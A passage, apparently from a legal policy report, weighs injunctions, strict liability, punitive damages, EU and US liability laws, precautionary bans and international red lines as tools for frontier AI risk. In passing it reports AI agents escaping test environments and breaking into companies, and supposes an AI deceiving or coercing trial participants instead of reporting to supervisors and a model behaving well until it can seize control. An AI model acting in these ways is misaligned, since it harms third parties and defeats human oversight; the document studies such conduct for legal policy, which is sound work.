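| The danger is imminent | Signs that someone is preparing an attack, or that the model is already out of control | The developer's logs and intelligence agencies |
| No alternative would work | Reasons why closing accounts or tightening safeguards would fail | Mostly the developer |
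| The order is worth its cost | The effect on customers and revenue | The developer |

A ban on the ability itself would require proof of only the first row. The developer holds much of the evidence for the other rows and has a strong incentive to dispute it, so even a cooperative judge could need weeks to reach a decision.

Proving imminence is likely to cause the longest delay. The best time to stop a dangerous model is before its release, when the developer still has the only copy, but at that point Commerce may struggle to show that anyone is about to misuse it. After release, the signs of an attack may be easier to find, but there is less time to act on them. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, a court can order the developer to stop distributing it but cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

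## Strict liability: paying for harm without proof of fault

A claimant who sues an AI company for negligence has to prove that it was careless. Under strict liability, the claimant still has to prove harm and causation, but not carelessness. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the main reason for considering such a rule, which is that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. Under negligence, a careful company would owe nothing, and the people its agents harmed would bear the loss. English judges faced a similar problem in the 1860s.

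### A burst reservoir

John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts while digging and did not seal them properly. Soon after they filled the reservoir, the water broke through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had known nothing about the shafts, and the law at the time did not hold him responsible for his contractors' carelessness.

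Fletcher won anyway. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), though Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

English courts have narrowed this rule a great deal, so it may not cover an AI model that escapes from a data centre. In 2003 the House of Lords confined it to exceptionally dangerous uses of land and confirmed that it does not cover personal injury. American courts developed the idea into strict liability for *abnormally dangerous* activities such as blasting with explosives.

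### Is a frontier model abnormally dangerous?

Many American courts use six factors from section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law. The judge weighs them together, and no single factor is decisive. The table shows how they apply to training and releasing a frontier model.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
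| High risk of some harm | AI agents have already broken into outside companies | Most of what a model does is harmless |
| Harm likely to be great | A serious failure could kill many people | The incidents so far have been far smaller |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Developers cannot predict everything a model will do | Better barriers would have prevented some escapes |
| Not a common activity | Only a few companies train frontier models | Businesses of every kind use them |
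| Unsuitable location | A model on the internet can reach almost anyone | Software has no neighbourhood, so the factor barely applies |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | An extreme disaster would outweigh any benefit | The models are useful across the economy |

A case over a chemical spill near Chicago shows how important the factor about reasonable care can be. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked thousands of gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable. The railway that ran the yard sued the manufacturer for the clean-up, which cost almost $1 million. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner, who had co-written the 1974 article on the cost of precise laws, refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable. The chemical had not corroded the tank. Someone had probably failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, and Posner thought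 negligence law could deal with that kind of carelessness.

An AI developer could similarly argue that its agents escaped only because an engineer set up the test environment badly. But that defence is risky, because saying that care would have prevented the accident invites a negligence claim.

The claimant would answer that the danger lies in the technology. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that programmers do not write the procedure a machine-learning system uses to turn an input into an output, so they often cannot predict or explain the result. If so, a developer could take every known precaution and still release a dangerous model. The argument is weaker for training on isolated computers than for releasing a model to the public, although OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July 2026.

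A court could reasonably decide either way. The test in the newer Restatement (Third) is mainly whether an activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Developers would probably do worse under that version, because the usefulness of their models would no longer count in their favour.

A legislature could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model state bill that treats frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. The bill would bar a company from arguing in its defense that the model "acted on its own". Startups, university researchers and users would not be liable. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues in its findings that victims and companies further down the supply chain could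 neither absorb nor insure losses on that scale.

### Deciding how much of a risky activity to do

Courts in negligence cases judge how carefully people act, but rarely whether they should have acted at all. A judge may find that a driver was going too fast, but will rarely consider whether the trip was worth making. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argued that this gives people a reason to take care but no reason to limit how often they do something that remains dangerous when done carefully. Strict liability gives them a reason to do both.

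Suppose an AI company can release up to four models a year, and each causes an average of $30 million of harm to outsiders even when the company takes reasonable care. Later models are less profitable than the first because they compete with it. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Model | Profit after paying for care | Expected harm to outsiders | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
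| First | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Second | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Third | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Fourth | 10 | 30 | −20 |

Under negligence, the company owes nothing for the remaining harm if it takes reasonable care, so it does so and releases all four models. Its profit is $175 million, but outsiders lose $120 million, so the overall gain is $55 million. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm, so it stops after two models and the overall gain rises to $80 million.

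The main advantage of strict liability over a bright-line prohibition is that the company sets its own limit, using what it knows, and pays if it gets the limit wrong. Nobody had to decide in advance that two models was the right number. To reach the same result with a ban, a legislature would need to know the company's profits and risks, and would have to update the limit whenever they changed.

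The company will make the right decision about releasing each model only if its profits reflect the model's full value. If the third model also brought $10 million of benefits to people who paid nothing for it, releasing it would be worthwhile overall, but the company would still hold it back. Strict liability can therefore be overbroad in practice, even though it forbids nothing. Victims can also become careless if they expect full compensation, so courts often reduce or refuse damages when the victim was partly to blame.

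### Shavell's case for regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between making companies pay for harm and regulating them beforehand.

1. *Who knows more about the risk?* If the company does, liability lets it act on that knowledge. AI developers know their own models best, but if they do not understand the risks well either, their advantage over a regulator is smaller.
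2. *Can the company pay for the harm?* If not, it will treat the part it cannot pay as someone else's problem.
3. *Would anybody sue?* People may not sue if the harm is spread thinly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. A person whose savings disappear in a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the code.
4. *What does the system cost to run?* Courts spend money on liability mainly when someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise safe companies as well as dangerous ones.

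Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative costs usually favour liability, while the risk that whoever caused the harm can't pay or won't be sued favours regulation. He concluded that governments should often use both. For frontier AI, the cost of supervision is a fairly weak objection to regulation because there are few developers to supervise.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is a more serious problem. In an earlier statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. It also expected liability to sometimes penalise the wrong people and leave victims uncompensated, and said courts might be slow to adapt because they can rule only on the cases before them.

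### When nobody can pay

Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected payout is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a twentieth of what the risk would justify on safety. The gap grows if the company can keep its assets out of claimants' reach, for example by releasing the model through a subsidiary.

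The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster caused a loss of this kind. Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, liable without fault and without limit, but required it to have only ¥120 billion per site in insurance or other financial security. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion. TEPCO could not pay that, so the government set up a fund to finance the payments and took control of the company.

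The Future of Life Institute's bill has the same weakness, because it would reserve its strictest rule for catastrophes, where the developer is least likely to be able to pay. The bill's premise that victims cannot absorb such losses is correct, but in many cases the developer couldn't absorb them either.

Compulsory insurance can help with losses in the billions. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect a company before covering it, and to charge more if its precautions were poor. But no insurer could cover a disaster that destroyed much of the world economy. A catastrophe that killed everyone or ended organised government would leave no court to award damages, so the threat of paying them gives a company no reason to avoid that outcome.

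### Weil's answer

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law would need three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. Nobody can collect damages after the largest disasters, so he had already proposed in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that courts charge for the risk of such disasters when a smaller, related accident occurs.

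Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem to its human supervisors, and some of the participants fall ill. The injuries are modest, and the developer can pay for them. But the accident shows that the developer released a system willing to harm people to complete a task, without knowing how far it would go. Weil would add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the uninsurable disaster that the developer risked.

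Suppose, to use invented figures, that at release the system had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. It also had a 10% chance of causing an accident like the one in the drug trial, with $5 million in injuries. The court would set punitive damages at $1 billion ($100 million divided by 10%) so that the developer's expected payment equaled the expected loss.

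Suppose a $60 million precaution would cut both risks by 90%. If the developer had to pay only compensation, the precaution would save it an average of $450,000, so the developer would not take it. With punitive damages, the saving rises to about $90 million, so it would. Punitive damages make the developer pay for the risk while it still has the money and a court still exists to order the payment.

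American law would make Weil's proposal hard to adopt. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they would have to drop that condition. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 it also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. An earlier case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), gives Weil some support. The Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But TXO had acted in bad faith, unlike a careful AI developer.

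The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award is $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. The same uncertainty affects the Hand formula in negligence cases, but an error there matters only if it changes whether the precaution was worthwhile, while here any error changes the award. An award could also bankrupt the developer, so Weil combines his proposal with compulsory insurance.

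More basically, some disasters may not be preceded by smaller accidents. A model trying to take control of important systems might behave well until it could succeed, so nobody would have a reason to sue beforehand. Punitive damages would also do little to reduce a risk if the precautions that prevent small accidents don't affect it. Weil's proposal is a good way to deal with harm too large for a company to pay for when warnings are common and have the same causes as the disaster, but it cannot replace regulation for dangers that arrive without warning.

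### Europe's new product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

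Suppose a medical app tells a man with symptoms of a heart attack to rest, and he suffers lasting damage. He would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but he would have to show that a defect caused the advice, which could be hard if nobody can explain the model's answer. The directive lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once he shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to disprove it.

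Liability under the directive is not fully strict. A developer can escape it by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. The defence could exclude harm from unexpected abilities and behaviours, for which strict liability would be most useful. The directive also compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, so a company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its systems.

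In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for other claims. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to obtain evidence and to connect a company's fault with the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

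### Proposals in the United States

American officials disagree about whether existing law is enough. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be, or whether the developer or the user should pay when an agent does damage. California's SB 53 does not resolve either question because, according to a California State Senate press release, it creates no new liability for harm.

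Claimants can sometimes use American product liability law. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* held that a chatbot app could be a product, and let a claim go ahead against the developer over the chatbot's alleged role in a minor's suicide. But when a claim is about a product's design, this law often resembles negligence. The proposed AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would generally require a claimant to prove that the developer could reasonably have used a safer design. Claimants may be unable to prove this if nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model that reliably stays under control.

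Several proposals from late 2026 deal specifically with AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help more than customers do, because they have no contract with the developer and never chose to take the risk.

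Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to do the opposite and give companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. A company that cannot be sued has less reason to hide its mistakes, and regulators could learn from those mistakes. But immunity would remove the incentive in Shavell's example to release fewer dangerous models, and victims would bear their own losses.

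*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would also create federal safety standards and a power to block models. AI break-ins are so hard to prosecute because prosecutors must prove intent. The liability rule would avoid this problem because it covers actions that nobody intended. States could add stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs' office. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

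### Open-weight models

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could be hardest on developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These developers cannot recall the copies and often earn nothing from them, while the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, correct faults and raise its prices to cover damages.

Suppose releasing an open-weight model would bring $500 million in benefits to its users and $20 million to its developer, and cause $50 million in expected harm. The total benefits would far exceed the harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $30 million. If most open-weight models are like this, strict liability could stop developers from releasing them even if no law bans them.

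One reply is that the developer's lack of control makes these models more dangerous, and is therefore a reason for liability. An exemption would also let a company avoid paying for the harm a risky model causes by giving the model away. Another reply is that legislators can limit what the original developer pays for. Under the EU's directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

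A similar limit in the SAFE AI Act would protect a developer from claims over a version that a stranger had altered. But a criminal who removes a model's safeguards is often hard to find and seldom has enough money to compensate the victims. Congress would have to choose between leaving those victims without compensation and making the developer pay for harm it could no longer prevent.

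## Precautionary bans, from food additives to the EU AI Act

Strict liability works by making companies pay for damage, which doesn't help if the damage is too large for anyone to pay for. A *precautionary ban* prohibits something before it has been shown to cause harm, often until someone shows that it is safe. Governments have used such bans on food and chemicals for decades, so there is a long record of how they work.

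### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The usual justification for these bans is the *precautionary principle*, which has a weak version and a strong one. Governments adopted the weak version in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under Principle 15, a government facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The government must still decide whether a measure is worth its cost.

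In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, went further. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. They also wanted the person proposing the activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof. On a strict reading, nobody may go ahead with a possibly harmful activity until they have shown it is safe.

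The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests on 100 new chemicals show that 50 are safe and 10 are harmful, and leave the other 40 in doubt. If the government has to prove harm, it can ban only 10 and the other 90 go on sale, but if manufacturers have to prove safety, only 50 do. Requiring proof of safety also makes manufacturers pay for the tests and gives them a reason to finish quickly, because they lose sales while they wait.

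American law on food colourings puts the burden of proof on manufacturers. A dye is illegal until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists it as safe. Listing requires convincing evidence of "a reasonable certainty of no harm", according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The word "reasonable" matters because nobody could prove that a dye will never hurt anyone.

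### The Delaney Clause

In the autumn of 1950, many American children fell ill after eating Halloween sweets that contained a permitted orange dye, according to the FDA's *Color Additives History*. The same year, Representative James Delaney began hearings on chemicals in food. The hearings led to the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed for food additives in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960. It bars any additive that the FDA finds to cause cancer in humans or animals.

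For dangers other than cancer, the FDA considers how much of an additive people are likely to consume and what margin of safety experts recommend. For cancer, it only has to decide whether the additive causes the disease in an appropriate test. If it does, the additive is illegal at any dose.

Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, defended this rigidity before Congress in 1960. He said that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, so officials had no basis for using discretion. If scientists found a way, he would ask Congress to change the law. Legislators also thought the public would lose very little from a ban on some dyes. Delaney said colourings "have no value at all, except so-called eye appeal."

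By the 1980s scientists could estimate small risks, and the FDA tried to use those estimates. In 1986 it approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA argued that it could ignore any risk below one in a million, under the legal doctrine that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

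The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen, et al., Petitioners, v. Dr. Frank Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk, because of the mould toxins that the FDA permits in peanuts. But it ruled "with some reluctance" that Congress had left no exception for trivial risks. It also rejected the FDA's argument that a dye with so small a risk did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. If the rule had become unreasonable, the judges said, the FDA should go to Congress. They wrote that this moment "may well have arrived", but that the court could not provide the escape the FDA wanted.

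The two risks differed greatly, although both were called "trivial". The panel's worst-case figures imply about 27 extra cancers over the lifetimes of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time if all of them had used the red dye, and about a hundredth of one cancer if all had used the orange dye. A regulator weighing costs and benefits might reasonably have banned the red dye and allowed the orange one, but the Delaney Clause treated them identically.

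The court also pointed out that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one that the FDA could approve despite its one-in-10-million risk of another fatal illness.

### How the ban grew, and how Congress cut it back

The Delaney Clause became broader without any change in its wording, because scientists tested more chemicals and their instruments improved. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that only four substances were known to cause cancer in humans in 1958. By 1978, 37 were known to cause it in humans and more than 500 in animals, including some vitamins and other nutrients. The court thought the industry was exaggerating the threat to the food supply, partly because the law has a separate exemption for ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe.

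A related rule for livestock shows more clearly how better instruments can widen a ban. Farmers may give animals a drug that causes cancer if an approved test finds no residue of it in the meat. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked government lawyers whether a residue too small to pose a significant risk could count as no residue. The lawyers concluded in the *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995) that it could not if the test detected it. A more sensitive test could therefore make a drug illegal even though the meat had not changed. A law that banned AI models with any trace of a dangerous ability would likewise cover more models as testing improved.

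Congress stepped in when a ban threatened a product that many people wanted. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, which had caused bladder tumours in rats at high doses. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters objected. By November Congress had suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It kept renewing the suspension and dropped the label requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

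The Delaney Clause covered some pesticide residues in processed food. The EPA wanted to ignore residues with trivial risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that it could not. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and applied the "reasonable certainty of no harm" test to them instead. The clause still applies to other additives and to dyes, although some newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it.

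These two episodes partly bear out Flemming's expectation that Congress would correct the rule if the science changed. But Congress is more likely to rescue a popular sweetener than an obscure dye.

### The slow ban on Red No. 3

The history of the dye Red No. 3 suggests that even an automatic ban can be slow. When Congress tightened the law in 1960, it let manufacturers keep using established dyes for two and a half years while testing them, and allowed the FDA to extend that period. The FDA permanently approved Red No. 3 for food and swallowed medicines in 1969, but its approval for cosmetics was still provisional in 1987.

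In 1990, after studies had found thyroid tumours in rats, the FDA ended its approval of Red Dye No. 3 for cosmetics. Two years later it said it intended to do the same for food, according to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*, but it did not follow through. In 2022 campaigners petitioned it to act, arguing that its 1990 finding already required a ban in food, as DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains. The FDA agreed to the ban in January 2025 and gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply, and drug manufacturers until January 2028. The dye will therefore have remained legal in food for almost 37 years after the FDA ended its approval for cosmetics.

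The evidence and the legal test were the same for both uses, but the default was different. The approval for cosmetics was temporary and ended when the FDA declined to renew it, while the approval for food was permanent and continued until the FDA revoked it. The Delaney Clause required the FDA to act against a dye that causes cancer, but set no deadline.

The delay probably did little harm. The rats developed cancer through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, and the FDA (2025) says the evidence does not support claims that the dye in food endangers people. Officials may have been slow because they saw no danger, and could have used the general safety test against a dye that worried them more. Even so, a ban can be as slow as a trial if an agency has to start the process.

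### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Supporters of AI *red lines*, or absolute limits on the use or behaviour of AI systems, often cite earlier product bans. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, mention lawn darts, which an American safety agency banned in 1988 after they had killed a few people. The ban is a good argument against waiting for many deaths, but it is not an example of banning a product before it has killed anyone.

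The EU's AI Act comes closer to precaution. Article 5 originally banned eight practices, starting in February 2025, and an amendment added two more in December 2026. The table sorts them by what a regulator has to prove.

| Practice | What must be proved besides the practice itself | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | Nothing | Conduct |
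| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Nothing, but medical and safety uses are exempt | Conduct |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality | Nothing, but some labelling of lawfully acquired data is exempt | Conduct |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Nothing, but police may search for missing people, suspects in serious crimes and imminent threats to life | Conduct, with exceptions |
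| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | The prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits | Conduct, narrowly defined |
| Social scoring | Bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to where the data came from | Harm |
| Manipulation or deception | Distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | Harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship | Distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | Harm |
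| Making intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person | No explicit consent, plus a forbidden purpose or inadequate safeguards | Purpose or lack of care |
| Making child sexual abuse material | A forbidden purpose or inadequate safeguards | Purpose or lack of care |

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between absolute and relative prohibitions. The legal guide *Chapter II* goes too far when it says that all ten prohibitions have no route to compliance and no exception for consent, because consent determines whether an intimate image of an adult is legal.

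Even the conduct bans need interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the ban on scraping faces does not cover a company that collects them to train a generator of fictitious people, because the system will not identify anyone. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but this ban does not stop it from using the same software on its customers. The EU's reason is that workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse, but the ban leaves out others who cannot easily refuse, such as benefit claimants.

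For the harm-based bans, the guidelines count financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Distorting people's behaviour counts even if the company did not intend it. The ban on social scoring also covers private companies. For example, an insurer could break it by using unrelated spending data from a bank to raise the price of life insurance.

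Under these tests, a regulator has to do much of the work that a negligence claimant would. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, accepts that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

### The 2026 amendment

The two newest bans cover "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI-generated child abuse images. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 included neither. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in March 2026 while the European Parliament was proposing its own, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final regulation is dated 8 July, and the bans apply from 2 December (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*). That is about nine months after the Council's proposal, much faster than the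 American cases on rent software. However, the harm was already well known, so legislators had less to argue about than they would with a speculative danger.

The drafters had to deal with general-purpose image generators, which can produce fake nudes but mostly do not. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the conditions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A developer breaks the law if its system is intended to make the forbidden images, or if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make those images.

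This rule is close to a pure conduct ban for an app that advertises fake nudes. For a general image generator, it is closer to a negligence rule that does not require injury, because the regulator has to show that the safeguards were inadequate but does not have to find a victim. The compromise is sensible, since banning every system capable of making such images could remove most image generators from the market.

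### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks any of the ten bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum fine is €700 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, and €140,000 for a small nudification business with €2 million in turnover.

Enforcement has been slow to start. In September 2026, 19 months after the first bans took effect, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only in mid-2026.

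On the day the nudification ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

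One day is too short to judge the ban. The Commission had already begun pressing the companies that lead users to the apps. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping the apps off their services. This approach may prove more effective than the ban, because an app store is much easier to find and fine than an anonymous website.

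### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against the strong precautionary principle, that it forbids every choice because doing nothing has risks too. If a regulator keeps a new heart drug off the market until someone proves it safe, some patients will die of heart disease while they wait. The principle therefore forbids both approving the drug, which might harm people, and withholding it. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They are more likely to notice a vivid or unfamiliar danger than the loss of a benefit they never had.

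Substituting one dye for another, as in *Public Citizen*, is a small example of this problem. The objection does not apply to the Rio version, which lets a government compare the risks on both sides. It also does not show that every precautionary ban is a mistake, since banning a risky dye creates no comparable danger if the alternative is a cake without colouring.

Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a similar one in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case if three conditions hold:

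1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to an outcome they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster would not justify a ban.

Suppose that banning an activity would sacrifice $10 billion in benefits, and that allowing it might cause a $10 trillion disaster. On expected costs, the ban is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above one in 1,000. If experts' estimates range from one in 100 to one in 100,000, this calculation cannot determine whether the ban is worthwhile, but the narrower principle still favours it. The principle stops working if the ban might also lead to a disaster, for instance by preventing the development of a vaccine needed later.

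A legislature can reverse a mistaken ban, unlike an extinction. But lifting a ban can take decades, as the Delaney Clause shows, and the people who needed the benefits in the meantime may lose them permanently.

None of the practices in Article 5 is a catastrophe in this sense. An employer that monitors its workers' emotions may harm them, but legislators could see the harm and respond. The case for these bans is that the practices violate people's rights or are worth too little to justify the harm. The narrower principle is more relevant to superintelligence, where the worst case could be permanent. But people who expect advanced AI to cure diseases would say that Gardiner's second condition is not met, because they care a great deal about the benefits a ban would give up.

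## Banning what AI systems do: autonomous replication and break-ins

The ten bans in Article 5 apply to what people and companies do with AI. Some scientists also want to ban things an AI system might do by itself, such as copying itself to other computers or breaking into them. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of one of the forum's councils, calls the first kind "unacceptable AI uses" and the second "unacceptable AI behaviours". An employer that monitors its workers' emotions has chosen to do so, and a regulator can fine it. But when an AI agent breaks into a company's servers during a test, perhaps nobody chose the break-in, so legislators have to decide who should be held responsible.

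### From the Beijing statement to the Manchester Compact

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The first in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance", whether they make exact copies or new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these. The scientists wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, as manufacturers do under American law on food dyes.

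In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The call, which more than 300 prominent people have signed, asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, though the campaign does not endorse any particular red line.

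The organisers hoped that a summit in India in February 2026 would endorse some first red lines and that UN talks in Geneva in July would define them. By December, they wanted either the General Assembly to pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing countries to start negotiating a treaty. Even if the plan had succeeded, it would have led only to the start of treaty talks by their end-of-2026 deadline, not to an enforceable ban.

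By early December governments had not agreed on any red lines of this kind. At the UN General Assembly in September, leaders pressed for stronger safeguards while President Trump promoted "super intelligence" (Euronews, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The same month, all members of the G20 group of large economies backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026), including China and Russia (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That would be about 11 months after the campaign's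 deadline.

Six days later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists its four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
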